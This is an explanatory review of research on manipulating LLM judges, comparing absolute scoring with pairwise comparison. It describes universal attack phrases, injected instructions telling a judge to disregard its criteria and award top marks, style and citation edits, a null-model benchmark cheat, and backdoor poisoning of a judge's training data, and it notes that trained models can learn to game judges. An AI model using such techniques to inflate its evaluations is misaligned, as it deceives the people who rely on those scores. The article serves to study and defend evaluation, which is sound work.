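# Absolute Scores and Pairwise Comparisons: Which Way of Using an LLM Judge Is Easier to Manipulate?

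## How does a language model judge text by score or by comparison?

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can grade text as well as write it. Someone gives the model a task, an answer to that task and a criterion, and the model returns a verdict. Researchers call this practice LLM-as-a-judge and the grading model the judge. It spread because human graders are slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of the practice. In that study, GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched each other.

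Most LLM judges use one of two formats. In absolute scoring, also called pointwise scoring, the judge rates a single answer with a number on a fixed scale. In pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two answers to the same prompt or declares a tie. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security research on judges, separates the formats by how many answers the judge evaluates at once and adds a listwise format for three or more.

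Whether an LLM judge scores texts or compares them affects how easily someone can manipulate the result. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024) found in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* that adding a short phrase pushed numeric scores close to the maximum but barely moved pairwise choices, and they recommended comparison as a defence. Later studies found the same for some attacks and the opposite for others. Knowing what each format computes helps explain why.

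### One prompt, judged in both formats

*REIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a large comparison of judge models, includes an example in which the prompt asks for the most common word in a text that begins "Humans are created in the image of God" and continues "from a spiritual perspective and from a physical perspective". One answer lists only "from", "a" and "perspective". The other is a full sentence claiming that the most common word is "humans" and that it appears twice. The list is correct because each of its three words occurs twice. "Humans" occurs only once, so the second answer is wrong, although it reads better and gives a reason.

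A scoring judge handles these answers in two separate calls. Each call contains the prompt, one answer and an instruction to rate it. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reprints one such template, which asks for a rating from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). A decent judge might give the list a 4 and the sentence a 2. A comparing judge gets both answers in one call and is asked which is better, and its whole output can be a single letter. Some set-ups force a choice, while others allow a tie. The survey also describes a version with two kinds of tie, one for two good answers and one for two bad ones.

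A judge's instructions can stay nearly the same whether it scores answers or compares them, which makes a fair experiment possible. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) prints both of its prompts in full. Each tells the judge to check an answer against a list of formatting instructions, ignore length and be objective. The pairwise prompt also warns against favouring an answer because of its position, and the scoring prompt asks for a number from 1 to 7.

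### What a score is

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. So there are two ways to read a score off a judge. The simple one takes the number that the judge prints. The other looks at the probabilities behind it and computes the expected score:

expected score = Σ k · P(k), summed over every number k on the scale,

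where P(k) is the probability of the number k, rescaled so that the probabilities over the whole scale add up to 1.

*Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) gives an example from a GPT-4o judge that scores from 0 to 100. If the judge assigns 60% probability to "30" and 40% to "40", the expected score is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 40 = 34. A judge that prints its most likely number would output 30. If a small edit to the answer shifts the probabilities to 55% and 45%, the expected score rises to 34.5 but the printed score stays at 30, so someone measuring manipulation by the printed score would miss the effect.

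The expected score also seems to measure quality better. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared it with the most likely verdict across several judges, formats and datasets, and the expected score agreed better with human labels in 92 of 120 cases. Calculating it requires access to the judge's probabilities. Raina and colleagues could not get these from GPT-3.5's interface, so they used the printed number for that judge.

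### What a comparison is

F(i,j) is the probability that the judge picks answer i when it sees i first and j second. Judges often favour an answer because of its position. Zheng and colleagues generated pairs of very similar answers, had three judges compare each pair, then swapped the order and asked again. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65.0% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2%, and Claude-v1 in 23.8%. The test was deliberately hard, and even people could not always tell the answers apart, but an attacker's answer may well be closely matched with its rival too.

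The usual remedy is order swapping, which means running each comparison in both orders and combining the results. Raina and colleagues average the two:

p_ij = ½ [F(i,j) + 1 − F(j,i)].

F(j,i) is the probability that j wins when it comes first, so the second half of the formula uses 1 − F(j,i), the probability that i wins when it comes second. Suppose the judge picks i with probability 0.8 when i comes first, and picks j with probability 0.6 when j comes first. Then p_ij = ½ (0.8 + 0.4) = 0.6, a mild preference for i. Zheng and colleagues use a stricter rule: an answer wins only if the judge prefers it in both orders, and anything else is a tie. With the same numbers, their rule gives a tie because the judge tends to pick whichever answer comes first.

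Swapping the order of the candidates removes the unfairness but doesn't restore the lost information. A judge that always picks the first candidate has F = 1 in both orders, so p_ij = ½ for every pair. *LLM Comparative Assessment* (2023) points out that such a judge is unbiased after swapping but useless, because it rates all candidates as equally good.

Comparisons can still produce something that looks like a score. With N answers to the same prompt, Raina and colleagues take each answer's average win probability,

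s_n = (1/N) Σ p_nj, summed over all N answers j,

and sort by it to get a ranking. (The sum includes the answer against itself, which counts as ½.) The cost is much higher. Scoring N answers takes N calls to the judge, while comparing every pair in both orders takes N(N − 1). For one of their datasets, with 16 summaries of each article, that is 16 calls against 240.

Because p_ij and p_ji always add up to 1, the average of s_n across all the answers is always ½, so manipulation can raise one answer's s_n only by lowering another's. A scoring judge, by contrast, can give every answer a 5.

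### From hidden quality to choices, and from scores to preferences

A standard way to connect the two formats is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians devised for paired comparisons and which also underlies chess ratings. It supposes that each answer has a single hidden quality u, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the gap:

P(a beats b) = σ(u_a − u_b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

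If u_a = 2 and u_b = 1, the gap is 1 and answer a wins about 73% of the time. Qualities of 9 and 8 give the same 73%, so comparisons alone can't show whether both answers are good or both are bad. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives this win probability by treating the gap as a noisy quantity that follows a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavy tails) centred on u_a − u_b. The probability that the noisy gap is above zero is then σ(u_a − u_b), with the unit of quality set by the spread of the noise.

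Under this model, the same trick can also look strong or weak depending on how far an answer trails its rival. Suppose an edit adds 2 to an answer's apparent quality. An answer that trails by 1 goes from a 27% chance of winning to 73%, so the likely winner changes. An answer that trails by 5 only goes from under 1% to about 5%. A scoring judge with room left on its scale could show the full rise in both cases. Part of the apparent gap between the two formats may come from studies defining success differently for each.

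Real judges fit the model only roughly. The model assumes each text has a single hidden quality, which rules out cycles in which a usually beats b, b usually beats c and c usually beats a. Tripathi and colleagues list this kind of inconsistency among the known problems of pairwise judging.

Turning scores into a preference is simpler. The judge scores each answer in a separate call, and the answer with the higher score is the preferred one. On a 9-point scale, however, Wang and colleagues found that comparing the most likely scores produced a tie for 17% of pairs with GPT-4o as the judge and for 35% with the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. On those tied pairs, the expected scores agreed with the human label about 70% of the time, so many of the ties hid a real difference. An experimenter who uses only whole-number scores will therefore record fewer preferences, and fewer changes of preference,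 than one who uses expected scores from the same judge.

Once both formats yield preferences, researchers can count flips in each, where a flip is a change in which of two answers the judge ranks higher. But converting scores to preferences discards the size of the lead, so 5 to 2 and 5 to 4 both count as a win.

Some designs combine features of both formats. Wang and colleagues also test a version in which the judge sees two answers together and scores each one, so the output looks absolute even though the judge could compare the answers. In either format, the judge can also be given a fixed reference answer, so even a judge scoring a single submission has something to compare it with. Zheng and colleagues added a reference answer to pairwise comparisons of two models' answers to ten maths questions, with each pair shown in both orders. GPT-4 wrongly accepted an incorrect answer in 3 of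 20 trials, down from 14 of 20 without the reference. How easily a judge can be manipulated probably depends more on what it is shown than on whether it outputs a number or a letter.

### Who the attacker is

The attacker here is someone who submits an answer and wants a better verdict than it deserves. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, call this a content-author attack. In their account, the attacker controls every word of their own submission and can hide instructions in it. They cannot change the judge's prompt or its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), and they cannot see or alter the competing answer. The attacker could be a student whose exam a model marks, a developer who enters a model in a public benchmark, or a programmer who can leave comments in code that a judge will review. Digital signatures and encrypted channels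 do not prevent this attack, because the tampered text really does come from its registered author.

Attackers in this position still vary in what they know. Some have only feedback from the judge or a set of manual tricks. Li and colleagues also allow for attackers who have the evaluation prompt and scoring rules and can search for the best wording. An attacker without access to the judge can develop an attack on another model and hope that it transfers, which is how Raina and colleagues built their phrases.

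An attacker's goal depends on the judging format. Against a judge that assigns scores, the attacker tries to make the top score the judge's most likely output. For a judge that compares two answers, *Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks* (2025) writes the original verdict as f(x, a, b), where x is the prompt and a and b are the answers. It defines the attack as an addition δ to b alone that changes the verdict to the one the attacker wants.

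*BadJudge* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies a stronger attacker, who can also tamper with the judge itself. This attacker triples their own score by planting a one-token trigger in 1% of the judge's training data. That is a different problem, and choosing between scores and comparisons is unlikely to fix it.

A model in training can end up in the submitter's position even if nobody intends to cheat. Developers sometimes replace human labels with a model's judgements, called AI feedback. They use this feedback either to train a reward model, which gives any single answer a number, or as a direct reward for the model that is learning to write answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a now established version in which a judge grades answers against a written rubric. Training reinforces whatever raises the judge's verdict, whether or not the answer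 deserves it, and the effects on training depend on the pipeline.

### Three ways to move a verdict

A universal attack phrase is a short string meant to improve a judge's verdict on any answer that contains it. Raina and colleagues add the phrase to the end of one answer and leave the rival answers unchanged. The attacker searches once for words that improve verdicts across many sample texts, then reuses the resulting phrase on other answers. The phrase doesn't have to make sense to a human reader.

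An injected instruction is text inside the answer that tells the judge how to rule. In the word-counting example, whoever wrote the wrong answer could add a line telling the judge to disregard its earlier criteria and award a 5, or to choose this answer over the other. This can work because the judge receives its instructions and the answer it is grading as one stream of text, and can mistake one for the other. Li and colleagues test several such templates, with separate versions for scoring and comparison because "award a 5" doesn't work on a judge that picks a letter.

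A distractor feature is a trait that is irrelevant to the stated criterion but appeals to the judge. Tripathi and colleagues study a confident tone, wordiness and flattery. Under their definition, rewriting an answer to add such a feature must not change its quality on the criterion, so any resulting change in the verdict is an error. These features can occur naturally, as with the polish of the wrong "humans" answer, but people can also search for them. *Turning Bias into Bugs* presents a program that learns, from the returned scores alone, which style edits raise a judge's score while keeping the answer's meaning. In *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025), persuasive wording raised the scores of incorrect maths solutions by up to 8% on average.

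These categories sometimes overlap, since an optimised phrase can happen to read like praise or a command. The distinction still matters in practice because an operator might filter out a strange string or a blatant order to the judge, but filtering out a confident tone would also remove many good answers.

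## What did the original experiment find?

The claim that comparison resists manipulation better than scoring comes from one set of experiments, which Raina and colleagues presented in November 2024 at EMNLP, a large conference on language processing. This was the first study of adversarial attacks on general-purpose LLM judges. They searched for universal attack phrases separately for scoring and for comparison, and measured how far each phrase moved a text up a ranking. They tested four judges, all now outdated: Google's FlanT5-XL, with 3 billion parameters, Meta's Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B from the French company Mistral, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

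### The texts and the prompts

The experiments used two existing collections of rated texts. For one of them, *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) gathered summaries of 100 news articles from 16 summarisation systems and had people rate each summary on coherence, consistency (agreement with the facts in the article), fluency and relevance. Raina and colleagues averaged the four ratings to get an overall one.

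The second collection, TopicalChat, contains conversations. Mehri and Eskenazi (2020), in *USR*, took 60 of them, collected six possible next replies for each and had people rate the replies. People wrote two of the six replies, although Raina and colleagues describe them all as machine-generated. The human replies make some of the comparisons lopsided, because raters gave the newly written ones an average of 4.80 out of 5 for overall quality, while the machine replies averaged between 2.29 and 2.76.

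The scoring prompts came from G-Eval, an earlier scoring method. They contained a definition of the criterion, the evaluation steps and an instruction to reply with only a number, typically from 1 to 5. The comparison prompt contained only the article, two summaries and a single question, such as which summary is more coherent. The two formats therefore differed in their instructions as well as in the number of summaries shown, whereas Tripathi and colleagues later used closely matched prompts.

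The two formats also differed in how closely their rankings matched human ones. Raina and colleagues measured this before the attacks using Spearman correlation (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation). On overall SummEval quality, FlanT5-XL reached 0.546 when comparing and 0.246 when scoring. On overall TopicalChat quality, the two were nearly level, at 0.388 and 0.362. For a fairer test, the researchers also attacked the criterion in each collection on which the formats' correlations were closest. For TopicalChat this was continuity, with 0.435 for comparison and 0.432 for scoring. For SummEval it was consistency, where comparison was still ahead, at 0.471 to 0.377.

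### The search for a phrase

Raina and colleagues used 20% of the articles and conversations to search for phrases and kept the other 80% for testing, which came to 80 articles and 48 conversations. The search used only two candidate texts for each article or conversation, so they found each phrase using 40 summaries or 24 replies.

The search itself is simple. It tries every word in an English word list at the end of the sample texts and keeps the one that raises the average verdict most. Then it tries every word again after that one, and so on up to four words. In symbols, the next word is

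w_(l+1) = the word w that maximises the mean over texts x of s(x + w_1 … w_l + w),

where s is the expected score for a scoring judge and the average win probability for a comparing judge. The search is greedy, meaning that it never goes back to replace an earlier word. It also has to add a word at each step, even if no word on the list helps.

The main experiment used eight phrases, one for each combination of collection, format and criterion. All eight came from attacks on FlanT5-XL, which served as the surrogate, or stand-in, for the other three judges. The scoring phrases are mostly strings of praise in rare or odd words, while several of the comparison phrases contain fragments that mean nothing to a human reader.

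A score out of 5 and a win probability have different units, so the researchers needed a measure that fits both. They used average rank. Take the 16 summaries of one article, add the phrase to one of them, leave the other 15 alone and note where the altered summary lands in the judge's ranking. Do this for each summary in turn and for every article, then average:

average rank = (1/NM) Σ r_nm, summed over all N candidates and M articles,

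where r_nm is the rank of candidate n for article m when only that candidate carries the phrase. A phrase with no effect leaves the average at 8.50 for 16 summaries and at 3.50 for six replies. A phrase that always puts its text first gives 1.

### Results on the surrogate judge

With four-word phrases, Raina and colleagues got these results on FlanT5-XL. Each cell gives the figure before and after the attack.

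| Texts and criterion | Mean score (1–5) | Rank under scoring | Win probability | Rank under comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval, overall | 3.73 → 4.74 | 8.50 → 1.03 | 50.0% → 51.3% | 8.50 → 7.96 |
| SummEval, consistency | 3.88 → 4.35 | 8.50 → 1.71 | 50.0% → 57.1% | 8.50 → 6.32 |
| TopicalChat, overall | 2.93 → 4.63 | 3.50 → 1.07 | 50.0% → 53.9% | 3.50 → 3.16 |

On overall SummEval quality, the phrase moved nearly any summary to first place under scoring, but up by only about half a place under comparison. Poor judging can't fully explain this gap. The scoring judge rated these summaries poorly even without the phrase, which might make it easier to fool, but the gap is just as clear on overall TopicalChat quality, where the two formats worked about equally well without the phrase.

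The scoring attack needed very little text. On TopicalChat, a single word raised the mean overall score from 2.93 to 3.61 and improved the average rank from 3.50 to 1.54. On SummEval, two words brought the average rank to 1.18. Part of the reason is that FlanT5-XL gave all the summaries similar scores. Before the attack, the 16 systems' average scores ranged only from 3.61 to 3.79, so a rise of a few tenths could move a summary above most of the others.

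Pairwise comparison could be manipulated too. Texts with the consistency phrase won 57.1% of their comparisons on average and rose more than two places. Raina and colleagues call comparative judges mildly vulnerable, but people tend to omit this when they repeat the finding.

The fourth contest, on TopicalChat continuity, should be the fairest, but its scoring results are unreliable. Under comparison, the phrase reached a win probability of 54.1% and a rank of 3.12. Under scoring, the paper reports a rise from 3.02 to 4.32 and a rank of 1.86, but it prints the same table of results for both FlanT5-XL and GPT-3.5. The numbers almost certainly belong to GPT-3.5, because every candidate's average in the table is a whole number of points divided by 48, the number of test conversations. GPT-3.5 gave whole-number scores, which always produce such averages, whereas FlanT5-XL's expected scores would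 do so only by chance. How far the phrase moved FlanT5-XL's own continuity scores is therefore unknown.

### Was the attack on comparison a serious one?

A weak result against comparison could mean that comparison is robust or that the attack was bad, and there are several signs of a bad attack. The clearest is that the win probability did not rise steadily as the overall SummEval phrase grew. It was 52.8% with one word, 46.5% with two, 54.5% with three and 51.3% with four. The two-word version left a summary worse off than no attack. The headline rank of 7.96 comes from the four-word version, although the first three words alone did better, with a rank of 6.97.

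A working greedy search shouldn't behave like this, at least on texts like those it searched over. Raina and colleagues break the results down by whether the competing summaries came from the two systems used in the search. When both did, the four-word phrase left the win probability on new articles unchanged at 50.0%, even though the search had seen that kind of pairing.

The small sample probably contributed to this result. A phrase for comparisons has to work against any rival summary, but the search used only two summaries per article, so the rivals varied very little. An attacker with a larger budget could search against all 16. The other phrases did better (on consistency, the fourth word raised the win probability from 51.9% to 57.1%), which suggests that the outcome depends a good deal on the particular search. Each figure comes from a single phrase, so we can't tell how much a second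 search would have changed it.

Raina and colleagues also tried a more sophisticated optimiser, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which other researchers had developed to get chatbots to ignore their safety training. It uses the model's internal gradients to decide which tokens to swap. Starting from the overall SummEval phrase for comparison, it improved the rank only from 7.96 to 7.88, and on TopicalChat the rank slipped from 3.16 to 3.18. The method also failed on the scoring phrases, where it weakened the rank from 1.03 to 2.42 on SummEval and from 1.07 to 3.56 on TopicalChat, which is slightly worse than no attack. Because it made even nearly perfect phrases much worse, its failure to improve the mediocre comparison phrases by much is weak evidence that comparison is robust. The researchers ran it with default settings, and tuning might have helped.

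The safest reading is that a search that takes little compute easily fools this model when it scores texts, but mostly fails when the model compares them. That difference matters in practice because many attackers will use such methods, but it doesn't show how much a determined attacker could achieve against comparison. Raina and colleagues suggest that comparison is harder to fool because a phrase must work against every rival text. They also tested whether the obstacle was having to win from both positions.

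### What happened on other judges

Raina and colleagues then tried the phrases they had found on FlanT5-XL on the other three models. They write in their abstract that scores can rise so drastically that judges give the maximum whatever the text. That happened in some cases, but the full results are much more uneven.

The judges were most vulnerable when scoring continuity on TopicalChat. A single added word raised GPT-3.5's average score from 3.02 to 4.85 and improved the average rank from 3.50 to 1.21, even though GPT-3.5 was the best judge of continuity in the experiment, with a correlation of 0.577 with human ratings. The same word raised Mistral-7B's average score from 2.01 to 3.30, for an average rank of 1.23. With Llama-2 as the judge, the average rank improved to 1.02.

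For overall quality on TopicalChat, the result depended on the judge and the length of the phrase. The four-word phrase raised Llama-2's average score from 2.32 to 3.09. This was still far below the maximum, but the average rank was 1.09 because Llama-2 had given all six kinds of reply almost the same score before the attack. Mistral-7B's average score barely changed, from 1.57 to 1.61. GPT-3.5's rose from 2.57 to 3.61 with three words, then fell to 2.36 with the fourth. Raina and colleagues think that longer phrases may fit the quirks of the surrogate too closely to work on a different model.

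On SummEval, the overall phrase raised Llama-2's scores but lowered those of the other two judges. GPT-3.5's average fell from 3.76 to 3.52, and the rank worsened from 8.50 to 9.48. Mistral-7B's average fell from 1.92 to 1.83, with a rank of 10.46. Mistral-7B's result is weak evidence of robustness, because its SummEval scores had a correlation of only 0.102 with human ratings. GPT-3.5's result is more informative, because its scores tracked human ratings well, with a correlation of 0.525. The researchers suggest that judgements of a general quality may be harder than judgements of a specific quality to manipulate with a phrase developed on another model.

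An attacker who already has a good answer could lower its score by adding a phrase that raises scores on average. With the four-word continuity phrase, the average score GPT-3.5 gave still rose to 4.32, but its score for the kind of reply it had originally rated highest fell from 3.73 to 3.06.

The judges might still have been vulnerable to an attacker with direct access. Raina and colleagues also ran the search on Llama-2 itself, and the resulting scoring phrases worked as well as the transferred ones or better. Failed transfer therefore probably reflects a mismatch between two models more than any strength in the second.

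Raina and colleagues never tested GPT-3.5 as a comparing judge, because of the cost. Attacking each of 16 summaries in turn and comparing it with the other 15 in both orders takes 480 calls per article, or 38,400 for the 80 test articles, against 1,280 for scoring. This leaves a large gap in the evidence, because the contrast between formats does not include the strongest judge in the study. The comparison phrases had at best a mild effect on Llama-2 and Mistral-7B, which is unsurprising because they had hardly worked on the model they came from. The researchers did not report a direct search for phrases against either model's comparisons.

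### A scoring judge that resisted

One result in the paper's appendix suggests that format alone doesn't explain how easily a judge is manipulated. Raina and colleagues also ran their search on UniEval, a judge that scores one text at a time but was trained specially for evaluation. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation*, built it from T5, the model family that FlanT5 also comes from. UniEval receives a yes-or-no question, such as whether a summary is coherent. Its score, which runs from 0 to 1, is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

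The search got almost nowhere, even though it attacked UniEval directly:

| Quality | UniEval score, before → after four words | Average rank after (8.50 before) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.80 → 0.73 | 11.90 |
| Coherence | 0.78 → 0.61 | 12.35 |
| Consistency | 0.89 → 0.89 | 9.75 |
| Fluency | 0.74 → 0.77 | 7.26 |

Even the best phrases the search found clearly lowered UniEval's scores for overall quality and coherence. Only fluency scores rose, and the gain was modest. On overall quality, UniEval was therefore harder to manipulate when scoring single texts than FlanT5-XL was when comparing pairs. The two models were trained differently and tested with different phrases, so this isn't a controlled comparison of the formats, but it does show that scoring texts individually doesn't by itself make a judge easy to fool.

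Zhong and colleagues report that they trained UniEval on data they made themselves, without human scores, and used SummEval only as a benchmark. Raina and colleagues instead describe UniEval as fine-tuned on SummEval, which would suggest a simple explanation for the result, that the judge had already learned from the texts in the test. In Zhong and colleagues' training data, the good examples were human-written reference summaries, and the bad examples were the same summaries, deliberately damaged. To make a summary incoherent, they swapped in a sentence from another summary. To make one disfluent, they repeated, deleted or shuffled a stretch of words. Each quality had 30,000 examples, half of them damaged.

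That training may well be why the attack failed. UniEval learned to give lower scores to decent summaries with something wrong in them, and a few odd words added to the end of a summary are a similar kind of damage. The explanation doesn't fit perfectly, because the attack had some success only on fluency, where the training damage looks most like a string of stray words. FlanT5-XL and the other judges worked from a prompt alone, with no training on damaged texts for this purpose, and the large gap between scoring and comparison is a finding about judges of that kind.

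### Detecting the phrases

The phrases read so oddly that a filter might catch them. Raina and colleagues tested a filter based on perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. They computed it with the base version of Mistral-7B and flagged any text above a threshold. Their test set was half clean texts and half attacked ones. They summarised the results with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that had been attacked) and recall (the share of attacked texts that the filter flagged).

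The best F1 scores ran from about 0.70 to 0.82, which the researchers consider fairly effective. That description is generous, because a filter that flags everything already scores 0.67 when half the texts are attacked. For the four-word overall phrase on SummEval, precision was 64.7% and recall 81.3%, which means the filter wrongly flagged about 44% of clean summaries. In a batch of 1,000 summaries with 10 attacked ones, it would catch 8 of the 10 and wrongly flag about 440 others. The equivalent false-alarm rate on TopicalChat was lower, at about 23%, but still far too high for an exam or a public benchmark. An attacker who knew about the filter could also look for phrases that read more naturally, as Raina and colleagues acknowledge.

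Raina and colleagues' advice to switch to comparison is fair within their experiment, at least for an operator whose judge is a small prompted model. Some later accounts omit the finding's qualifications. In their 2026 survey, Al Masoud and colleagues write that the study found inflated scores on all inputs and an attack success rate of up to about 70%. However, Raina and colleagues reported ranks, average scores and win probabilities, with no such success rate, and on SummEval, GPT-3.5 gave the attacked summaries lower scores than the originals.

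## Do later attacks show the same gap?

Most later studies attack judges in only one of the two formats, so they can show that a format can be manipulated but not which one is easier to manipulate. The few that attack both mostly find scoring more vulnerable, as Raina and colleagues did. But these newer attacks also make pairwise judges pick the wrong answer far more often than the original phrases did.

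### Fifteen attacks on both formats

Li and colleagues ran the broadest test, using RobustJudge, a framework they revised in August 2026. It covers 15 attacks and eight tasks: machine translation, news summaries, three kinds of coding work, logic puzzles, competition maths and professional knowledge. Each item has a good reference answer. A small model, OpenChat-3.5, writes a deliberately poor answer, people check that it is poor, and the attacker then alters it. A scoring judge rates the altered answer alone, while a comparing judge sees it next to the reference, once in each order.

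Eight of the attacks are fixed tricks, mostly injected instructions, and the other seven search for wording that fools the judge. On machine translation, with four open models as judges, the Combined Attack, which merges several kinds of injected instruction, was the strongest for every judge on every measure. It succeeded in 94.55% of cases under scoring and 51.06% under comparison. These percentages aren't strictly comparable, because almost any unearned rise in score counts as a success under scoring, while success under comparison requires the judge to choose a bad translation over a good one. Still, a judge that fails to choose the good translation about half the time isn't robust.

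RobustJudge also includes the word search that Raina and colleagues used, but the search did badly even against scoring. Li and colleagues report that word-search and gradient-based attacks transferred poorly between models. For all four judges, the attacked answers scored lower on average than the change in their quality would predict. Each search had a limited budget, so an attacker with a larger one might do better.

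Few researchers have the budget to rerun the original search. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reuses one of Raina and colleagues' TopicalChat phrases against a scoring judge, because a new search through a 20,000-word list would take 80,000 calls to the judge for every training text. At that rate, repeating the search on just the 24 replies used in the original TopicalChat search would take about 1.9 million calls. This helps explain why there is much more evidence on injected instructions and rewritten answers than on universal phrases.

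#### Results by task and prompt

Comparison failed less often on machine translation than on summaries. Averaged over three attacks and four judges, it failed in 35.3% of translation cases, 69.6% of news summaries and 74.0% of code summaries. On logic, maths and knowledge questions it failed in 28% to 31% of cases. Li and colleagues suggest that a judge of summaries has to weigh partly subjective qualities such as fluency, which makes surface tricks hard to tell from good writing. Some of the failures may not be due to the attack, since a judge might dislike a reference summary anyway. But the original phrases barely changed FlanT5-XL's comparisons of news summaries, and the high failure rate on news summaries here suggests that this probably wasn't because the task was easy.

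The judge's prompt mattered even more. Li and colleagues tested three widely used prompt templates on the translation task, using only pairwise comparison. With Mistral-7B as the judge, one type of injected instruction succeeded 37.50% of the time under a plain template and 96.25% under the template from Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark. With Llama-3.1-8B, however, the same attack never succeeded under the Arena-Hard template but succeeded 73.33% of the time under one from Google.

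These results also make the headline gap look less reliable. In the template test, the Combined Attack's average success rate over the four judges was about 20%, 25% and 27% for the three templates. In the main experiment, which used the same attack and task but probably a different prompt, it was 51.06%. If the main experiment had used one of these three templates, pairwise comparison would have looked much safer.

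An operator can also use this sensitivity to defend a judge. Li and colleagues tuned a comparison prompt against one attack on Chinese-to-English translation, then tested it more widely. The tuned prompt cut Mistral-7B's failure rate under that attack from 96.25% to 14.17%, but the Combined Attack still succeeded against the same judge 38.33% of the time.

#### More than two candidates

If one rival answer makes a judge harder to fool, several might help more. Li and colleagues tested this on news summaries and code summaries, with OpenChat-3.5 as the judge. The judge chose the best of 2 to 10 candidates, one of which contained an attack. The attacked answer won less often as the number of candidates grew, with the largest drop from two candidates to three.

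Part of that fall would occur even if the judge chose at random, because it would pick the attacked answer half the time from two candidates, a third of the time from three and a tenth from ten. The falling success rate therefore doesn't by itself show that extra candidates make the judge more discerning, though they do make it harder for an attacked answer to come first. The order of the attacks also changed, with one that imitates the judge's own reasoning consistently beating the Combined Attack, which had been the strongest in the main experiment.

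Li and colleagues describe this test as exploratory, and it covers only one small judge. Overall, they conclude that comparison is partially robust, which fits their data better than a general claim that it is safe.

Li and colleagues also tested seven attacks on ten judges, some much stronger, using absolute scoring. The average success rate was 71.26% against GPT-4o, 82.82% against GPT-5 and 92.10% against gpt-oss-120B, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model. After allowing for changes in quality, the scores GPT-5 gave rose by only about 1.2 points out of 10 on average. One injection attack raised gpt-oss-120B's scores by 8.6 points. Li and colleagues give no pairwise comparison results for these three judges, so the difference between formats remains unmeasured for the strongest models in their study.

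### Style edits chosen by trial and error

*Turning Bias into Bugs* (Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents BITE, a style-editing program that also attacks both formats. BITE has 25 rounds per question to edit the answer, and it keeps the best versions as it goes. Its eight kinds of edit include extra length, a cheerful tone, formatting and invented citations. Yang and colleagues tested it on five judges, all larger or newer than those in the original experiment: OpenAI's o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama-3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B.

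The questions came from two chatbot benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard-Auto. Under scoring, the judge rated each answer from 1 to 9, and an attack succeeded if it raised the score by at least one point. Under comparison, the judge compared the answer with one from GPT-4o, in both orders, and an attack succeeded if it flipped the verdict.

Scoring was again easier to manipulate. On Arena-Hard-Auto's factual questions, BITE succeeded in 95.8% of cases under scoring and 76.9% under comparison. On its open-ended questions, the rates were 94.1% and 79.4%. The gap was larger on AlpacaEval's factual questions, at 96.0% and 69.5%. On AlpacaEval's open-ended questions, BITE's success rate under comparison was lower still, at 65.0%.

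Those success rates are high for a format that people recommend as a defence. BITE's edits also raised the average verdict for AlpacaEval answers against GPT-4o from −0.825 to 0.269, where a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1. That is equivalent to going from winning about 9% of comparisons to winning about 63%. The original phrases had changed the results of comparisons far less.

BITE had an advantage over a universal phrase because it worked on one answer at a time and got feedback from the judge it was attacking. Most of its power seems to come from making many attempts and keeping the best. When Yang and colleagues replaced the learned choice of edits with a random one, the attack still succeeded on 94.8% of AlpacaEval's factual questions under scoring and 64.7% under comparison. Some of the gain may also be luck, because an attacker who keeps the best of many versions will keep some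 that the judge favored by chance.

Some of the edits also changed more than style. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5 rate how well each kind of edit preserved an answer's meaning, on a scale from −1 to 1. Changes of length and format scored 1.000 or close to it, but invented citations scored 0.717. A judge that rewards a false citation has made a mistake about content as well as presentation.

Tripathi and colleagues found that comparison was more vulnerable than scoring to distractor features. BITE's result is a counterexample, so attacks through style don't always work better against the same format. *Can You Trick the Grader?* reports that persuasive language affected both scoring and comparison, and that telling the judge to resist persuasion didn't remove the effect.

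### One empty answer, three benchmarks

An older result shows that both formats can fail badly. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Zheng, Pang and colleagues built a "null model" that gives the same reply to every question. The reply contained nothing that would help a user, but they crafted it to exploit the way the benchmarks present answers to the judge.

Zheng, Pang and colleagues tested the null model on three benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard-Auto compare each answer with one from a fixed reference model, while MT-Bench gives a score out of 10. They report that the null model reached an 86.5% win rate on AlpacaEval after the benchmark's correction for length, 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 on MT-Bench. They assumed that an attacker couldn't see the benchmark questions, so the replies had to work on questions they weren't written for.

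A win rate and a score out of 10 have different units, so we can't tell from these figures which format was easier to cheat. They do show that the attack worked even when the judge saw a real answer alongside the fake one. Comparison should make an irrelevant reply easy to reject, because the judge also sees a relevant one, but that advantage disappears if the attacker's text changes how the judge interprets its task.

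The null-model trick has since become somewhat less effective. Yang and colleagues tested it on their five newer judges as a baseline for BITE. It still raised the average verdict on all five, by 0.42 to 1.09 points, but its average gain was only about half of BITE's. These averages combine scoring and comparison, so they don't show whether one format has improved more than the other.

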